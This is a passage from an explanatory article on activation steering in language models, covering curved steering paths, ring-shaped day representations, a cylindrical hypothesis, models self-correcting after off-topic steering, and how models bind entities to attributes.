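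They also fitted a curve through the model's normal answer probabilities and measured the total deviation of the steered model's probabilities from that curve. Lower scores in the table mean more natural answers.

| Concept | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the curved path scored 2.8 times better. Letters and ages don't form a ring, so the advantage isn't limited to cyclic concepts. Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in reverse, starting from natural sequences of answers and searching for the hidden states that would produce them. These states followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did.

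Both paths begin and end at the same states, so the method improves only the states between them. An experimenter who just wants to replace Monday with Thursday gains nothing from it. The method also requires an average state for each of many values of the concept, in a known order. These are easier to get for ages than for a trait like politeness.

### A ring or seven spokes?

A smooth curve through seven points doesn't show that the places between the points mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in the same Llama model, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They moved the hidden state around the ring in equal steps at layer 2. The steps hardly changed the model's output near each day but changed it quickly between days. The same movement changed the output more smoothly at layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had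 steered.

The model was least sensitive to small changes at the seven days. These regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the ring, like spokes.

Gupta and colleagues then tried to put a hidden state between two days by using sentences that gave both a day and a clock time, because Engels and colleagues had concluded that the rings represent time continuously. The clock time moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated words such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Steering along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, while steering in another direction changed it by one to two hours.

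In almost 50,000 excerpts from web pages, the hidden states also formed seven clusters with little between them. When a sentence expressed uncertainty between two days, the state mostly moved along a line from the centre instead of from one day to the next. This fits Olah's description of days as rays from a centre, with length as confidence, better than a continuous ring. If Olah's description is right, the curved path is better because it passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, not because every point on it has a meaning.

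### The cylindrical hypothesis

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* tries to explain why one vector has different effects on different prompts. It assumes that concepts are straight directions, not curved ones, and that they overlap. For each prompt, the hypothesis defines an axis from the state that produces the model's normal answer to the state that produces a fluent answer with the concept. This axis is a sum of contributions from many concepts.

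Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the target concept contributes (2, 1) and all the others together contribute (1, −1). The vertical parts cancel, so the sum is (3, 0) and the axis is horizontal. The steering vectors (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) both have a cosine of 0.97 with this axis, but the first leans towards the target concept and the second towards the others. According to the hypothesis, the first should bring out the concept more easily.

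The axis alone doesn't show which side is favourable. If the target had contributed (2, −1) and the others (1, 1), the sum would still be (3, 0), but the second vector would now be better. In a real model, the sideways part of a steering vector can point in any direction around the axis, which is why the hypothesis is cylindrical. Its term for the favourable directions is "sensitive sectors", and it simplifies the space around the axis to a plane.

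The tests used 100 concepts and two models. When the experimenters shrank the sideways part of the steering vector, they needed more strength to make the concept appear, but the text stayed coherent for longer. Pairs of prompts with similar axes didn't need similar strengths (correlation −0.034). This is consistent with the claim that the favourable side is unpredictable, but also with many other explanations. The experimenters also imposed cylindrical coordinates on their measurements from the start. The evidence for the cylinder is therefore weaker than the evidence that single prompts are hard to predict.

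Braun's results fit the second point. Vectors from different types of prompts tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, but much less consistently on the same questions. The hypothesis doesn't yet provide a way to fix these failures, because finding a prompt's axis requires an example of the desired answer.

### Models that correct themselves

Sometimes a vector works at first, but the model then returns to its original task. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate probabilities. While the models answered, the researchers added a sparse-autoencoder feature for an unrelated topic at every token. They set each feature's strength separately, aiming for first attempts that scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

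In one case, steering Llama-3.3-70B with a feature for body positions made it start explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better explanation, although the steering continued. The first attempt scored 0, and the second, which contained a stray reference to a law of optics, scored 75.

When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 percent of its answers and improved in 3.8 percent. Llama-3.1-8B and the Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters each recovered successfully less than 1 percent of the time. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. The difference between models may be due to size, but they also differ in architecture and training. McKenzie and colleagues chose the layer for the largest model partly because it gave clearer results, and they counted only recoveries that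 were explicit in the model's answer.

A control experiment suggests that the steered model restarts its answer because it reads its own off-topic text, not because it detects the added vector. McKenzie and colleagues had the same model, without steering, continue the beginnings of derailed answers. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the steered model on the same prompts, so the off-topic text alone is enough to trigger a restart. After restarting, the model improved its answer about 95 percent of the time without steering, but only about half the time with it.

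The improvement after the restart is harder to explain, because relevant text accounts for only about half of it. Under steering, continuations scored 8.7 with no text before them and 30.4 after a relevant passage of matching length, so relevant text does help the model stay on topic. But the model's own text after a correction scored 54.5.

Experimenters can change how often models recover from steering. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed it was off-topic raised successful recoveries from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. Ablating 26 features linked to self-correction lowered them to 2.8 percent, while ablating random features did not. Ablating such features could therefore help steering last, though the gain would be small. Self-correction also can't explain the wrong-way results on multiple-choice questions, where the model has no chance to reread its answer.

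### Who bites whom?

Even perfect concept vectors would leave out some of a sentence's meaning. The order of terms in a sum makes no difference, so

dog + bites + man = man + bites + dog

and the sum doesn't show who bites whom. This is called the binding problem. A transformer avoids part of it by keeping a separate hidden state for each token, but it still has to represent which tokens belong together.

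Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied texts that mention, for example, a green square and a blue circle. By intervening on hidden states, they found that models attach the same "binding ID" vector to a thing and to its attribute. With b₁ and b₂ as the two IDs, the states contain

- green + b₁ and square + b₁
- blue + b₂ and circle + b₂

This was observed in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families. The IDs form a continuous space rather than a fixed list of labels, and the closer two IDs are, the harder they are for the model to distinguish.

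The tags themselves are added, so they work only as long as the tokens keep separate states. If one adds up all four states, the result is

green + square + blue + circle + 2b₁ + 2b₂

and a blue square with a green circle would give exactly the same sum. To store the pairing in a single state, a model would need something more than adding tags, such as one direction for a dog that bites and another for a dog that somebody bites. With 1,000 nouns and five roles, that would take 5,000 vectors instead of 1,005.

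Feng and Steinhardt studied things and their attributes, so their result doesn't settle how models represent who does what to whom. An experimenter can supply some of the role information a vector lacks by choosing which token to edit. Adding a vector for "dog" at every token doesn't give the dog a role, but exchanging "man" for "dog" only at the token that names the biter might make the dog the biter.
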